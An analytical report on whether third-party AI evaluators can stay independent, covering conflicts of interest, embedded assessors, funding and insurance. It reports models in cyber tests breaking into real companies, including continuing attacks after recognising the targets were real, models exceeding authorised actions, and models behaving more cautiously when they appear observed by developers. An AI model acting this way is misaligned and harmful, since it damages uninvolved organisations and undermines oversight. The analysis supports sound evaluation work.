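OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is an example of vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of a supply chain, as when a brewery owns pubs. Promptfoo makes software that businesses use to attack their own AI applications before customers can. Many of those applications run on OpenAI's models, and others on its competitors' models.

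The purchase helps OpenAI fix its models, because the people who find weaknesses in them with Promptfoo's software now work for the company that can retrain them. But a business choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic may be using a test that OpenAI owns. OpenAI could improve the test faster for its own models than for its competitors' without being dishonest. Promptfoo's open-source licence limits this danger, because anyone can copy the existing code and develop it separately.

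Frontier developers also sell and invest in this market. OpenAI and Anthropic sell cyber defence and own shares in start-ups whose products they may use or compete with, and OpenAI explored buying Goodfire. Developers also share people with their suppliers. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, where he has chaired the committee that can delay a model's release on safety grounds.

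In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, Kolter (2025) said that frontier developers would buy Gray Swan's assessments but would want to make their models reliable themselves, because this is core technology for them. Gray Swan, he said, would sell protection to other businesses, each of which has its own idea of what is safe. A customer-service company, for instance, doesn't want its chatbot to start writing code. Kolter doubted that the big developers wanted to look after so many individual cases. Thirteen months later, OpenAI announced the Promptfoo deal, which gave it a tool for doing part of that work.

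Kolter's two roles have advantages for OpenAI. A board needs somebody who understands how models fail, and most such people have worked for a supplier. But OpenAI is a Gray Swan customer, so one of its board members gains when it buys more from Gray Swan. Anthropic and Meta also let Gray Swan test their models, so they trust a company whose co-founder helps to oversee their competitor. Confidentiality agreements and abstaining from certain decisions can deal with much of this, and there is no public evidence that Kolter has misused either position. Rival testers might still wonder whether they can compete for OpenAI's business on equal terms.

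### How one fault affected four developers

Irregular was testing models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google when its test environments failed in 2026. The failures affected all four developers and several organisations that had never heard of the tests. Irregular then had about 45 employees and had raised roughly $80 million, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

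In a typical test, Irregular tells a model to break into a fictional company inside a sealed computer environment. The developer turns off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. Because of a mistake in the set-up, some of these environments had a live internet connection, although the models' instructions said they had none. Some models found real organisations, mistook them for part of the exercise and broke in.

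Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the damage. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. It made four such attacks and continued each one after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details stolen from that system to get further into the company's network. An experimental model broke into a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

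Nobody noticed the breaches at the time. Anthropic found them only because OpenAI's disclosure of the separate Hugging Face attack prompted it to review 141,006 old test runs. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected anything either. The public then learned of the problem in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest breaches by Anthropic's models |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
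| 23 and 24 July | Anthropic reviews its old tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and starts contacting the victims |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models were involved too |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses a breach of one real website |
| 6 August | Meta discloses a breach of one outside service |
| Later in August | Irregular publishes its own account |
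| 18 September | Google confirms its three breaches |

The developers' disclosures add up to eight break-ins, but some of these probably hit the same victim, because Irregular says that models from different developers targeted the same real website. On these figures, between three and eight organisations were broken into.

### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation, which tested whether a model could help a dishonest employee get at a company's data. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name, and their background check missed that it matched a real website. The environment was connected to the internet, and in a handful of cases a model went to the real site instead of the simulated one. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.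 It also says the logs are hard to monitor because a cyberattack test is meant to produce suspicious activity. It has since added safeguards, expanded its manual checks and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions.

Even a rate of one incident in 10,000 simulations could produce several incidents a year, because Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before each release. If it ran 5,000 for each of 20 releases in a year, that rate would produce ten incidents.

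In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. He also says outsiders can't check anything in Irregular's account, which gives no total number of incidents, few dates and no way to tell whether the promised improvements have worked. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec doesn't accept the difficulty of monitoring the logs as an excuse, because monitoring them is "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing".

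The critics are right on the main point. Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, so a single evaluation with an unlucky company name can't explain all of them. The incidents had the internet connection in common. Irregular's statement that it has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached is less reassuring than it sounds, because its customers are the AI developers and the victims were other people.

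Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, was less harsh, though he could have gained from a competitor's embarrassment. He told Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that even a tester who follows every existing best practice probably needs new ones. In the same article, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Mittelsteadt has the better argument about these incidents, because the models got out through internet access that had been left open.

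Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure. According to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. Irregular deserves credit for the quick fix, but the connection had been open for about three months before anybody knew about the problem. His claim of time pressure is plausible, since Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. A tester with four large customers would also find it hard to tell one of them to delay a release.

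Irregular also wrote in August that it had delayed its report until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, which Google had not yet done. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular had declined to answer when Martin asked on 7 August whether the problem affected any other clients. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was only after Google's confirmation that Irregular acknowledged that all four developers' breaches came from the same problem and that it had told the developers in late July.

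The contracts may explain some of this silence. If Google's agreement resembles the excerpts that OpenAI published, Irregular could not have named Google without permission. It could perhaps have published a total without names, but it had so few customers that people would have guessed the names. So the developers' control over what a tester may publish probably delayed public knowledge of a fault at their shared supplier, and anyone who wanted to check their own systems for intruders had to wait.

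### The customers stayed

Omer Nevo, Irregular's co-founder, told Globes in September that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become stronger. OpenAI announced that the partnership would continue. Investors weren't put off either, as Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reports that Irregular was raising money from Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital, though the round wasn't final. The $1.5 billion valuation would be more than three times the $450 million that ComplexDiscovery gives for September 2025.

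This case is hard to reconcile with the theory that reputation disciplines suppliers. Newspapers around the world named Irregular as the company responsible for the failure, yet it seems to have gained business. Its customers may have judged, reasonably, that a firm that has just had such a failure will be more careful than one that hasn't. They may also have had no other supplier available at short notice. The harm fell on other companies, which had more reason than the customers to punish Irregular but no contracts with it to cancel.

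The new investors would add another connection between buyers and sellers. Thrive has put more than $1 billion into OpenAI, according to BTW Media's *Thrive Capital secures exclusive clause in OpenAI’s funding*. It would therefore own part of both the tester and OpenAI, whose models the tester tests.

### Sharing a tester

The Next Web (2026) called Irregular a single point of failure in frontier testing, although the article's list of incidents includes the Hugging Face attack, which happened in a test that OpenAI ran itself. If every developer built its own environments instead, each would have to hire scarce specialists to solve the same problems, and their results would be harder to compare. A shared supplier can also pass on warnings quickly. Irregular told OpenAI about a breach two days after hearing from Anthropic, and OpenAI might otherwise have taken months to find it.

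Suppose any test environment has a 10% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If four developers use four separate environments, the chance that at least one has a fault is $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%, and the chance that all four do is one in 10,000. If they share an environment, both chances are 10%. The average number of developers affected is 0.4 either way. Sharing makes failures rarer but larger, and it is the better choice if the supplier uses its customers' combined fees to lower that 10%.

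Large failures do extra harm because they interrupt everybody's testing at once. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, and a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. One firm's mistake may therefore have made cyber tests less informative for several developers during the same months.

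A test that overlooks a dangerous ability would be a worse failure than a leaky environment. If each tester has a 10% chance of missing the ability, two testers who work independently on the same model have a 1% chance of both missing it. Giving each developer a different tester would not provide this protection, because each model would still have only one tester. Developers would have to pay for overlapping tests, and the testers would have to use different methods.

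More testing also means more test environments that can leak. With two environments, the chance of at least one serious fault rises from 10% to 19%, so a second tester makes good containment more important. In July, some models tested by the UK AI Security Institute, which also works with several developers, went beyond what it had authorised after it deliberately gave them internet access. An OpenAI model took two unauthorised actions. The institute's safeguards had also failed, but OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and that staff contained the activity within about an hour.

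## Can evaluators paid by AI companies stay independent?

Irregular's customers choose it, pay it and have a say in what it publishes. Factories, car owners and bond issuers have long hired their own inspectors on similar terms, and economists have measured how honestly those inspectors report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order there has required factories with a high potential for pollution to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times, measures what the factory puts into the air and water, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

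*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found this system largely corrupt. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. In 29% of cases, auditors reported pollution as within the legal limit when it wasn't. The worst figures were for particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary of the study, auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit, when the true share was 59%. They reported nearly three-quarters of factories as just under the limit, presumably because a spotless report would have looked suspicious.

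Gujarat's audit system already had the kind of safeguards that people often propose for other auditors, but they weren't enough. A factory couldn't use the same audit firm for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could take away the licence of an auditor who filed false reports.

The researchers and the regulator changed the system for 233 randomly chosen factories out of 473. They randomly assigned each one an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges turned up unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

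Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as within the pollution limit when it wasn't, a fall of 23 percentage points. The pollution they reported was 50% to 70% higher. The factories then cut their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to the summary, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the pool paid them than when the factory did, so the system seems to have mattered more than the auditors' characters.

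The experiment can't show which of the changes did the most good, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a false report gains the auditor an amount $G$ in future business, and there is a 20% chance that a recheck exposes it. Lying pays unless the penalty $P$ satisfies

$$0.2\,P>G,\qquad\text{or}\qquad P>5G .$$

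If a frontier developer's business were worth $10 million a year to a testing firm, deterring the firm from leniency would take a loss of more than $50 million when it is caught, which a small firm couldn't pay. Assigning testers to developers at random reduces $G$, the tester's gain from leniency, because the developer can no longer reward a lenient tester with more work.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish polluters. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the factories, at least temporarily. The regulator also wanted better audits. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from one of the study's funders, it approved the changes and took part in the study team. The state government adopted the reforms in January 2015. A truthful report on an AI model would do less good if nobody with similar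 powers received it.

### Competing testers and bond ratings

More competition between auditors may not be a good alternative to assigning them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at 11,423 garages and other private testing stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and each extra competitor added to this effect up to about the sixth. These stations were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

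Drivers want a pass, and a station that provides one may keep a customer whose repairs and servicing are worth thousands of dollars. New stations, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient. This study only observed the market, so it is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. But competition had a larger effect where a car's results were easier to fake, which is hard to explain unless the testers were cheating.

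Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict, since companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite another study, in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

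Like a credit rating, an AI evaluation usually depends more on judgement than on measurement. When a model does something its instructions forbade, the evaluator has to judge whether the model was confused or was working against its developer. Even an honest evaluator who wants another contract may lean towards the more innocent explanation without noticing.

The current shortage of evaluators may help a little to keep them honest, because a developer that drops a strict one can't easily find another with the same skills. If the market grows and developers still choose their evaluators, New York's experience suggests that new firms will face the most pressure to be lenient. Rechecking could be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second evaluator to test, while a factory's waste water changes from day to day.

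### Amodei's pledge and OpenAI's reply

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. To check that developers slow down, he proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and practices. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that Amodei promised these evaluators access comparable to what Anthropic's own risk teams have and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a matching pledge of "employee-like access".

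Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic decided to fund this work directly because it was important and urgent, although it thinks the money should eventually come from an industry pool or from governments. Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of one customer, which is an advantage over a small evaluator. But it also has other business with Anthropic to protect, because in December 2025 the two had announced a partnership to bring Claude to large companies. New York's garages also had other business to protect, since repairs were worth far more to them than the test.

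In October it was still undecided what Faculty could see and how it would report, and both developers were negotiating with other evaluators. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October the two companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Such a ban would protect secrets but make a small evaluator's income more dependent on a single developer.

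Anthropic answered that this description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. This gives Anthropic a veto over the evaluators who have the least bargaining power and the most reason to please it. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

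### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also fired three employees that autumn. TheZvi describes them as safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors.

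The two accounts may overlap, because company policy often protects the information an evaluator most needs. It is unclear from either side's public statements what the three passed on or whether they had permission. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. If he is right about that, the dismissals made outside evaluation harder, whether or not they were justified.

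Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that having a million documents gets them no further than having none. But he also warns that auditors who have a desk in the office and go to the Friday drinks make friends there, and then find it difficult to criticise the company.

### What OpenAI's agreements allow

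OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes its agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two months earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluators and researchers, had set out what such agreements should contain. More than 200 researchers eventually signed it. Several signatories run organisations that would benefit from its demands, but others, such as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, don't. The table compares the letter's five conditions with the terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described.

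| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's terms, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developer and no payment that depends on their findings | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, apart from redactions. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Developers use several evaluators with different expertise and let them share their disagreements | Four assessors work on different questions |
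| Evaluators publish methods, findings and terms, subject to temporary redactions for a few reasons, and can go straight to the board | Apollo and Transluce may explain their limits. Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, but a board committee gets its full report |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation and funding that survives a harsh report | Transluce has no fee to lose, but OpenAI decides on every request for more access |
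| Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including one-to-one talks with staff | Assessors see selected models and records. Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement to talk properly with staff who aren't on an approved list |

The largest gap is in access. The non-profit Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will have six weeks with a handful of models, the transcripts of many earlier tests and some of OpenAI's internal evaluations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees.

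An employee who isn't on the approved list can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Someone who wants to report a problem their manager has hidden is unlikely to accept that. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo can publish what it heard only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo is allowed to say so.

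OpenAI may also ask for redactions, on looser terms than the letter's. The letter would allow them for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce's agreement covers intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include almost anything inside a company. Transluce can at least tell readers if the redactions affected its conclusions. OpenAI has promised not to ask Apollo to remove something simply because it is unfavourable.

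Transluce accepted a more serious restriction on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will test at least one of them but can't publish the results. A developer's newest and most capable models are usually internal, and a model can do damage before its release, as the breaches during testing in 2026 showed. If only the internal model behaved badly, the public report couldn't include that. The full version would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public would have to trust the committee to act on it.

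METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, but got a narrower job. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. METR can set its own priorities within that run. TheZvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main function.

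Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, and the title overstates the case. Transluce can publish conclusions OpenAI dislikes, list the access it didn't get and take disputes to the board committee. Apollo complained publicly about its limits within three weeks, which an evaluator controlled by OpenAI probably wouldn't have done. But the magazine is right about selection. OpenAI picked the assessors, agreed the questions with them and must approve the Transluce staff who come into its offices, although it says the checks concern security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Factories in Gujarat's reformed system had less control because they couldn't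 choose their auditor.

OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, which would bring the arrangement closer to Altman's pledge. Until the details are final, though, Transluce also has an incentive not to jeopardise its chance of a second invitation.

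The terms show how little bargaining power even respected evaluators have. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the open letter in a personal capacity in September, and in November his organisation accepted less than the letter's minimum. Transluce was probably right to accept, since the public will learn more from six weeks of limited access than from a refusal. But each evaluator that accepts for this reason makes it easier for developers to offer less.

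### Refusing the money isn't enough

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the Hugging Face attack, but it still depended on OpenAI's goodwill for access. METR and its partner Redwood Research changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

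This unusually candid admission shows that access can influence an evaluator in much the same way as a fee. The $G$ in the calculation above doesn't have to be money, because a charity that exists to investigate AI models may value being invited back more than any contract.

Personal ties are another difficulty. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. The field is small, and people who have built frontier models are often the best at testing them, so banning such ties would exclude much of the available talent. Cooling-off periods and public disclosure are more practical, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include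 both.

Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Others have criticised people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donated money and has long worried about AI. This second criticism is about donors and beliefs, so an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still struggle to persuade people who distrust its funders.

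Embedding may also affect test results. Krywko describes research in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI developer, though the effect was small on average. An evaluator based at OpenAI and working on its systems may therefore see slightly better behaviour than a member of the public would.

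### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Example | Pressure on the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic and Faculty | To keep the customer | The developer can end the work |
| Donors | METR, Transluce | To keep access and satisfy donors | A few people decide the budget |
| Investors or customers | Credit ratings sold to bond investors | To sell more reports | Few buyers pay to reduce harm to others |
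| An industry pool | Gujarat's central pool, though research money filled it | Depends on who runs the pool | Companies have to agree to pay |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute | To avoid political trouble | Public budgets and salaries |

Having the developer pay is quick, and the open letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings. But an evaluator paid a flat fee for one assessment can't be sure of being hired for the next. A multi-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel would be better, because the evaluator could publish a harsh report in the first year and still have work in the third.

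Credit ratings worked reasonably well when the people who used them paid for them. American agencies sold ratings to investors until about 1970, then began charging bond issuers. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy to read a rating without paying for it. This problem is worse for safety reports, which are supposed to be public.

A pool would stop evaluators from depending on the developer they assess for their fee, but only if the developers don't control it. If they ran it together, an evaluator that offended one of them could lose its work with all of them. In Gujarat the researchers assigned the auditors, and no factory could veto the choice. An AI pool would also need an outsider to assign evaluators, and two or three evaluators capable of each kind of assessment to give that outsider a choice. For now METR, Apollo and Transluce mostly examine different things.

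Pooled funding would be a minor expense for the industry. One dollar in every 10,000 of the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would provide $72.5 million a year. Anthropic's support for pooled funding suggests that at least one developer would contribute. Persuading every developer to give up choosing its own evaluator would be harder.

A government-funded evaluator does not need to please a paying customer, but OpenAI could still deny it access to the company's models. A government that hopes to attract AI investment might also dislike an embarrassing report, so a public evaluator needs some protection from ministers as well as developers.

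### Can donors pay for enough evaluators?

Donations to METR have grown very quickly. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. This comparison slightly overstates the growth, because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

If each of five frontier developers had a permanent team of 20 embedded evaluators, the 100 evaluators would cost roughly $100 million a year, at the earlier assumption of $1 million per specialist. METR's commitments would cover about eight and a half months of that. Donors could probably afford the rest, since $100 million is about a sixth of what Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave to all causes in fiscal 2025.

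But a team of 20 may be too small. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the team that builds the model, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees for all its work. When it investigated the Hugging Face attack, its investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

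Donor-funded evaluators will therefore probably run short of qualified people before they run short of money. A hundred embedded evaluators would equal a large fraction of the few hundred people who worked on frontier safety at non-profits and government institutes in late 2025. Many other qualified people work for the developers, often for much higher pay and with shares in the company. Someone who moved from OpenAI to METR and kept their OpenAI shares would have a direct financial interest in OpenAI's reputation.

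Much of the expected new money also comes from AI companies' shares. METR refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, so it will have to turn down part of what Anthropic's staff plan to give away. Evaluators without such a rule could grow faster, but a critical report that lowered Anthropic's share price would also reduce what their donors could give.

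## Can insurance and liability create the missing demand?

An insurer has to pay for the damage if tests of an AI system miss a fault, so it has a reason to want honest tests. A developer or a donor may lack that reason. Companies buy this insurance because of liability, the legal duty to pay for harm they have caused. A company that fears a large claim pays a yearly premium, and the insurer promises to pay such claims up to an agreed limit.

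Insurers can then reward safety with lower premiums. Suppose a company's AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. Insurers typically aim to pay out about half of their premiums in claims, so they would charge about $400,000. If monitoring software halves the risk, and the insurer can see that it does, the premium falls to about $200,000. The company then gains from buying the software if it costs less per year than this saving, even if the company doesn't care about the people its agent might harm.

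Insurance can also make the company careless, because somebody else now pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do enough to outweigh this carelessness. They can make the customer pay part of every loss, inspect its work or refuse to insure it. Some cyber insurers, for example, require customers to use a second proof of identity for each login. Trout works for a company that sells insurance for AI agents, though it didn't fund his paper.

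### The AIUC-1 standard

Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is trying to build this whole chain for AI agents. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann was among the investors in AIUC's first $15 million, and Ralston's Safe AI Fund has also invested. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports a further $40 million in funding.

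AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, contains more than 50 requirements under six headings: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC attacks an agent in thousands of simulated situations based on real failures, and repeats the tests every quarter. An outside audit firm collects evidence about the company's practices and writes a report. Schellman was the first firm to do this (2026). AIUC itself then issues the certificate.

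ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company to use the insurance in February 2026. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes more than 5,000 simulated attacks on ElevenLabs' voice agents, which answer customers' calls and book appointments for other businesses. The policy covers failures such as an agent giving a caller wrong information. AIUC says safer systems get better terms. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* puts AIUC's maximum coverage at $50 million in losses. Neely repeats a claim that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. If so, AIUC's largest policy would leave three-quarters of the loss uninsured.

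In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate chooses its own auditor. It also decides which of its agents to submit, because the standard doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser compares this with credit ratings paid for by bond issuers. AIUC's founders reply that, unlike a rating agency, they would lose money if an agent they certified failed.

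How much a certifier would lose from bad certificates depends on who carries the insurance risk. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC earns commission on policies that a partner insurer carries. Some of that commission is contingent, which usually means it shrinks when claims are high. Bad certificates would therefore reduce AIUC's income, but the partner would pay the claims. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has a commercial interest in how AIUC is judged. If its account is right, the partner insurer has the best reason to check AIUC's work.

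### Who covers AI losses, and who excludes them

Most insurance against AI losses comes from policies that don't mention AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites the broker Aon's estimate that over 90% of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way. If a chatbot defames a company, an ordinary liability policy may pay because nothing in it excludes chatbots. But the insurer probably never charged for that risk, so a customer who is careful with AI gets no discount.

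Insurers are now ending silent cover, often by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover under a general liability policy for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use the exclusions. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes exclusions that some insurers have written themselves. The table lists several of these exclusions alongside the cover on sale.

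| Insurer | Position on AI losses |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Covers errors by AI models, up to $50 million |
| AIUC and partner insurers | Cover failures of certified agents, up to $50 million by AIUC's account |
| Armilla | Tests a model before covering it, and refuses medical diagnosis and mental health |
| W.R. Berkley | Has an exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI |
| Philadelphia | Has drafted an exclusion for AI-generated content made for clients |
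| Hamilton Select | Excludes claims involving a professional's use of generative AI |
| AIG and Chubb | Can use Verisk's exclusions if they choose |

An insurer that files an AI exclusion may still pay for AI losses. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) found in April that many AI losses still fell under traditional policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers in October, calling exclusions a "backward step" and saying it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

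Exclusions could still help create demand for safety. A business that loses its silent cover may buy a policy from Armilla, which tests AI models for weaknesses and checks how the client manages risk. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) cites a Deloitte forecast that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion a year by 2032. AIUC warns that insurers are carrying large risks they haven't priced. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and see them as a campaign to sell new policies.

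Frontier developers, by contrast, can't buy enough insurance. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would pay for billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". EconoFact reports that OpenAI couldn't find as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. A developer that insures itself this way has no outside insurer to inspect its work.

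Insurance for executives might put some pressure on developers. The investor David Sacks, who sits on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could in some cases refuse to cover directors if staff had reported a safety problem internally. Directors would then have a good reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them down.

### Harm larger than the company

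Liability works much less well when a company couldn't pay for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In simplified form, a company spends $x$ on care, which lowers the probability of an accident to $p(x)$. An accident does harm $H$, and the company has assets $A$. Society is best off when the company minimises

$$x+p(x)\,H,$$

but the company's own costs are

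$$x+p(x)\,\min(H,A).$$

Suppose an AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A company with $50 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. A measure that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $25 million to the company. If the measure cost $30 million a year, the company would turn it down, even though the measure would prevent almost 17 times its cost in expected harm.

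The company has just as little reason to buy insurance. Full cover would cost at least $1 billion a year and save the company an expected $50 million. The rest of the premium would pay for compensation to victims that the company could never have paid itself.

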